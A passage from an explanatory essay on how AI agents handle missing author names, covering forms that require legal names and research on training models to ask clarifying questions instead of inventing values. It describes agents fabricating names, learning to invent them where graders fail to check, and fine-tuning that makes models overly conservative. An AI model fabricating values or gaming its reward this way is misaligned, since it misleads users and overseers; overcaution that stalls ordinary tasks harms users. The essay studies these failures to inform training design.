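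A third argument is that a realistic name protects the user better than a marker does. "Author not given" may make a curious reader look for the missing name, while "Corin Vasey" may satisfy them. This could sometimes work, and people do choose ordinary-looking pseudonyms for that reason. But a person who chooses a pseudonym knows about it, can check whether someone else already uses it, and can avoid reusing it. Joan can't do any of this if an agent invents a name without telling her, and she can ask for a decoy if she wants one.

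Some users want finished work, and a marker can look like a mistake in a polished release. This drawback is real but usually small. Joan will probably notice "author not given" when she looks over the release, whereas she could easily read past a plausible name. The complaints that led Anthropic to put users' email addresses in Claude Code's context suggest that at least some users don't want invented authors either.

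### Forms that require a true name

Everything so far applies only when nobody relies on the field to establish who the user is. A bank, an employer or a tax office will make decisions based on the name it receives, and an invented name may deceive it even if the agent didn't intend to. The user could then lose an account or be accused of fraud. A random name is no better here, because it is still false, however little it reveals.

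For such a form, the agent should ask for the name or stop before submitting. It can fill in the other fields first. A marker such as "not supplied" doesn't mislead anyone, but the recipient will probably reject the form, which may waste Joan's only attempt.

The agent should ask even if it already knows Joan's legal name. Suppose Joan wants to attend a fan-fiction convention as saltmarsh, and the convention checks tickets against identity documents. Her ticket has to show Joan Petrie, but her badge can show saltmarsh. If the agent enters both names, the form is accurate, but the organizers have a record that connects them. Joan should decide whether attending is worth that.

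An agent can't always tell which forms need a true name. A forum's "name" field will usually accept a pseudonym. But under the rules of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, a registrar can suspend or cancel a domain if its owner deliberately gave false contact details. A useful test is whether the recipient will rely on the name to pay someone, check an identity or hold someone to an agreement. If the agent still isn't sure, it should ask.

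Contributors to Linux add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The project used to require a real name there. Since 2023 it has asked for a "known identity", so it may accept an established pseudonym, but it still refuses anonymous contributions. Under its guidance on AI tools, agents must not add the line, because only a human can make the certification. An agent preparing a change for Linux should therefore leave the line for Joan to add, even if she has already told it which name she uses.

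An agent may also mistake a live form for a test. If Joan asks it to try out a registration page, it might submit an invented applicant to a real organization. Under a root-level rule in the new Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. On a registration page, then, the agent should check where the form sends its data before entering any name, and use a reserved domain for the address even if the page appears to be a test.

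## Can models be trained to ask or leave a field blank?

Training can make a model much more likely to ask for a missing value, but it can also make the model hesitate over tasks it could simply do. The experiments below trained models to ask for details that had been removed from requests, such as loan terms and error messages. None reported results for names or trained models to leave an optional field blank. How a trained agent would treat Joan's author field therefore depends on what its developers reward and how well the training generalizes to fields it didn't cover.

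### Removing a value on purpose

Developers usually create training examples by removing a value from a complete request. They then know which value is missing and what the agent should do about it, so they can produce thousands of examples without labeling each by hand.

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, describe a system that generates such examples from descriptions of tools, without running the tools themselves. It works roughly as follows:

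1. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, invents a user and writes a series of tool calls for that user, with realistic values.
2. It writes a request that would lead to those calls. It then predicts the calls again from the request, and the system discards the example if any of the original values have disappeared.
3. For a missing-value example, the model gets the complete request and a list of values to leave out. It writes a less complete request, a short question asking for those values, and the user's answer.
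4. A model checks the finished conversations and rejects any with made-up or placeholder values in the tool calls.
5. The developers fine-tune a smaller model on the conversations that remain. It learns to produce the question after the incomplete request, and the tool call after the answer.

In one example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% annual interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan. It calls the payment calculator only after the user answers $8,000 and 60 months. Each training example cost about 1.5 cents to produce.

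The same method could cover author names. A developer could start with "Release this program with saltmarsh as the author", delete the name, and label "Which name should I list as the author, or shall I leave it out?" as the right response. To teach the agent to leave the field blank, the developer would instead label a release with no author as the right response. But someone has to decide which label is right for each field, including fields that aren't in any tool's schema.

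Crouse and colleagues tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tool-calling tests with a category for requests that lack necessary values. Accuracy in that category rose from 7.0% to 30.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.0% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. It fell from 19.0% to 16.5% for Granite 4.1 3B, although that model improved on the multi-turn tests overall.

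The missing-value dialogues may explain only a small part of these gains. In a smaller run with 2,000 examples, leaving out all the simulated errors, including these dialogues, lowered accuracy on missing values from 22.0% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ordinary multi-turn tasks fell twice as much, from 41.0% to 35.0%. The models may have improved mainly from practicing long conversations with tools. The researchers didn't report how often the trained models asked needless questions.

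### When training makes a model too cautious

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) gave models a request and four possible responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, or saying that they can't help. They recorded which response each model assigned the highest probability. To create requests that need a follow-up question, they removed one required value from requests that people had written for real tools.

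They trained two small models in two ways. Fine-tuning showed the model only the right response to a request. Preference training showed it a right and a wrong response to the same request, and made the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the types of response, and accuracy on separate BFCL tasks where nothing was missing and the models should have called a tool.

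| Model | Training | F1 for choosing the right response | Accuracy when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary tool use | 29.7 | 57.9% |
| 4B | With When2Call fine-tuning | 48.1 | 51.7% |
| 4B | With When2Call preference training | 51.0 | 54.0% |
| 8B | Ordinary tool use | 31.9 | 62.2% |
| 8B | With When2Call fine-tuning | 49.4 | 57.5% |
| 8B | With When2Call preference training | 52.4 | 62.5% |

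Fine-tuning made both models better at choosing a response but worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers attribute the loss to the models becoming too conservative. Preference training avoided this loss for the larger model and reduced it for the smaller one. This may be partly because half of the preference examples paired a complete tool call, as the right response, with a faulty version, such as one missing a required value.

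The lost accuracy only roughly measures needless questions, because a model could also have lost accuracy by refusing or making a faulty call. The trained models asked in over half of the cases where they should have, but still often made up the missing value.

Ross and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's GPT-4 models did better than the ones they trained, but they compared scores from two different grading methods. When a judge model graded free-form answers from both groups, the 8B model with preference training scored 66.1 and the best GPT-4 model scored 64.6. These models are all old now, but the result suggests that a small amount of targeted training can make up for a large difference in size.

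### Clarifying questions from coding agents

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate 8B model, CLARITI, to write questions for a coding agent. The agent had to fix 250 software bugs whose descriptions lacked important information. GPT-5 played the user and answered the questions from the full descriptions.

| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug | Share of questions the user could answer |
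|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 | – |

Multiplying the last two columns gives an estimate of how many questions got no useful answer: about 3.2 of GPT-5's 5.1 and 1.9 of CLARITI's 3.0. The agent's bug-fix rate was 4.8 percentage points higher with the full description than with CLARITI's questions, so CLARITI still missed some questions that mattered.

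Fine-tuning on sample questions had helped little, with 24.2% of bugs fixed. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes questions, gets a score and becomes more likely to write ones that score well. The score averaged four measures: whether the description already contained the answers, whether the questions were specific to the bug, whether the user could answer them, and how much that kind of information usually helps. A set of questions that failed an early measure got no credit for the later ones.

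Without the measure of whether users could answer its questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than when it asked none. Asking more questions may therefore do almost nothing on its own to improve an agent's results.

The fourth measure would work poorly for author names. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the value of each kind of information from its relationship to whether the finished code passed its tests, and error messages had the highest weight. An author name doesn't affect whether a bug fix works, and none of the six kinds of information covers it. Joan could easily answer a question about her name, but training a model with this score would do little to encourage it to ask.

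*CONTRA* (2026), a newer method for coding agents, may have the same problem. It chooses questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. Agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all got higher F1 scores with it than with other ways of deciding what to ask. *CONTRA* also reports that models often miss necessary questions when developers leave the decision to them. But saltmarsh's program does the same thing no matter who is listed as its author, so a filter for changes in behavior would probably remove the question Joan needs.

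### How two rubrics would grade the author field

Benchmarks often use a model to grade agents against a rubric, which is a set of written rules. Developers can also use the grades as rewards in training, and then the exact wording of the rubric affects what the agent learns.

*UniACE* has two relevant rubrics. Under the first, which covers requests with missing values, an agent passes if it asks, explains what is missing, uses a reasonable default or correctly infers the value from the conversation. It fails if it invents a value or silently assumes an important one. The second rubric is stricter and fails any value that isn't in the user's request or the context, such as a flight date the user never gave. It makes exceptions for defaults like true or false and for obvious inferences, such as a limit of 5 when the user asks for the "top 5". But it also requires a score of zero if the user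 didn't explicitly state a value, which taken literally cancels the exceptions.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that handle tasks such as rebooking flights. Its judge accepts standard defaults and any value it can trace to something the user said, an earlier tool result, a company policy, simple arithmetic or a standard conversion, such as "ORD" for Chicago O'Hare. It counts any other value as fabricated, even if the call succeeds.

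Ratings run from 3 (no problem) to 1 (serious). A fabricated value gets a 2 if it goes into a harmless lookup, but a 1 if it goes to a tool that changes a record. Each conversation gets its worst rating across five categories, and a 1 is a fail. Across 12 voice systems, 43.5% of conversations got a 1, counting problems in all five categories.

Neither benchmark covers Joan's case, but their rules suggest the following grades for an agent preparing her fan-fiction program for release. In the EVA-Bench column, the release counts as a change to a record.

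| What the agent does | *UniACE*, missing values | *UniACE*, strict | EVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents "Corin Vasey" | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| Enters "author not given" | Unclear | Probably fail | Probably 1 |
| Copies Joan's work email from her settings | Pass if the judge accepts the inference | Unclear | 3, or 1 if the judge thinks it belongs to another context |
| Leaves an optional field blank | Probably pass | Pass | 3 |
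| Asks Joan | Pass | Pass if the judge thinks it had to ask | 3 |

An agent trained on any of these rubrics should learn not to write "Corin Vasey". But the strict *UniACE* rubric also fails placeholder data, and EVA-Bench lists "UNKNOWN" and "N/A" as examples of fabricated values. Rejecting these markers makes sense for a customer number, since a booking for customer "UNKNOWN" is useless, but a neutral marker in an author field is accurate.

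If "author not given" and "Corin Vasey" both get a 1, the agent has no reason to prefer the marker when it can't ask or leave the field blank. It could even learn to prefer the invented name, because a judge is more likely to notice "UNKNOWN" than a realistic name. The filter that Crouse and colleagues use would have a similar effect because it rejects conversations with placeholder values, so a model trained on the rest would get almost no practice with markers.

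EVA-Bench could also miss the use of Joan's work email address, because it accepts values from earlier tool results and an agent that reads her settings gets the address that way. The rubric does rule out values from a context where they don't apply, but the judge would need information showing that Joan keeps the two projects separate. An agent could therefore learn to replace invented names with real ones from the user's files, much as happened when Anthropic gave Claude Code the account email.

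Needless questions carry little penalty under these rules. EVA-Bench separately measures whether a conversation moves forward efficiently, but a developer who rewarded only the handling of missing values would encourage an agent to ask about everything. Tzanis and Klontzas's marking scheme counted every question as a failure, so rewarding an agent by that scheme would encourage it never to ask.

### A reward with four scores

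Developers could avoid some of these problems by scoring each outcome separately. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent enters the name the user wants | 1 |
| The agent asks | 0.6 |
| The agent leaves the field blank or uses a neutral marker | 0.3 |
| The agent invents a name, or enters one the user doesn't want | −4 |

If Joan has already given a name, the agent does best to use it. Otherwise, it does best to ask, or to leave the field blank if it can't.

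An agent can still score higher by filling in a name. It scores −4 if the name is penalized and 1 otherwise, so if the chance of a penalty is x, its expected score is (1 − x) − 4x, or 1 − 5x. That is higher than the score for asking if x is below 8%, and higher than the score for leaving the field blank if x is below 14%.

| Chance of the penalty | Expected score for filling in a name | Best choice if the agent can ask | Best choice if it can't |
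|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | Fill in | Fill in |
| 5% | 0.75 | Fill in | Fill in |
| 10% | 0.50 | Ask | Fill in |
| 20% | 0.00 | Ask | Leave blank |

The chance of a penalty might be low for two very different reasons. The agent may have good evidence for the name. If every file in the project already credits saltmarsh, there could be a 95% chance that Joan wants that name, and filling it in is reasonable. But the grader may also miss that the agent made the name up. If it catches only 5% of invented names and treats the rest as correct, inventing a name has the same expected reward as filling in a well-supported one.

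Without a penalty, the incentive to guess is much stronger. If a model scored 0 when caught inventing a name, as it does for failing a task on many benchmarks, inventing one would score higher on average than asking whenever the chance of being caught was below 40%.

Removing the name on purpose makes inventions easier to catch. The developers know that the request contains no author, so ordinary software can search the agent's output for one. But the software has to check everywhere the agent could put a name. If it checks every field in the tools' schemas but not the commands the agent types, an invented author in a Git command is never penalized and always scores 1. Even if the software catches half of all inventions, the agent may learn to invent names where the software doesn't check.

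With these scores, a question always earns more than a blank, so the agent would ask about the author of every test file. Developers could instead give a question 0.6 if the simulated user cares about the name and 0.1 otherwise. If a share q of users care, asking has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.5q, which is more than the 0.3 for a blank only if q is above 40%. The agent would then learn to ask before public releases, where many users care, and to leave the field blank in throwaway tests.

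But these proportions need a source. In the coding experiment, the simulated user answered from a bug report, which contains no information about whether its author has a pseudonym. Training for Joan's situation would need simulated users who keep some projects separate and don't always say so.

### Does the lesson carry over to new fields?

Some of what these models learned carried over to new material. Ross and colleagues trained on one collection of tools and tested on another. CLARITI was trained on software projects that weren't in its test. Crouse and colleagues replaced function names with random strings during training so that the model couldn't rely on them. Their Llama model then improved on two other groups of tests, from 24.0% to 46.0% and from 6.1% to 14.7%, but fell from 26.0% to 23.0% on airline customer service. These tests measured tool use in general, so they don't show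 whether the habit of asking carried over.

The results of these experiments may not apply to author fields, which often give the agent no clear sign that something is missing. A payment calculator can't work without the length of the loan, but a release usually goes through without an author's name, and the field may not be in any schema. A model could learn to always ask when a required value is missing and still write "Corin Vasey", because nothing told it that the name was required.

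*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), an Anthropic study of how to train models to behave as their developers intend, gives another reason for doubt. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, though giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

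Lindsey (December 2026) is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested blank fields, and asking for a missing name is a more ordinary habit than resisting misconduct. Still, their results suggest that training on thousands of examples of the rule "never invent an author" might stop an agent from inventing authors but not usernames or callsigns. Developers could also teach the agent the reasons for the rule, for example by having it advise users on what a public name field reveals or explain how an invented name could cause trouble for a stranger. If the findings on dilemmas apply here, an agent that had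 learned the reasons would be more likely to recognize the same problem in a field it had never seen. This is a guess that developers could easily test.

A developer could train one model on the rule and another on the reasons, using only dates, amounts and order numbers as missing values. The developer would then test both on tasks with blank author fields, email addresses and callsigns, some in schemas and some in commands. Invented names and needless questions should be counted separately, because a model that asked about every field would invent nothing but would annoy users. The test should also include fields that the model should fill in without asking, such as today's date on a draft letter.
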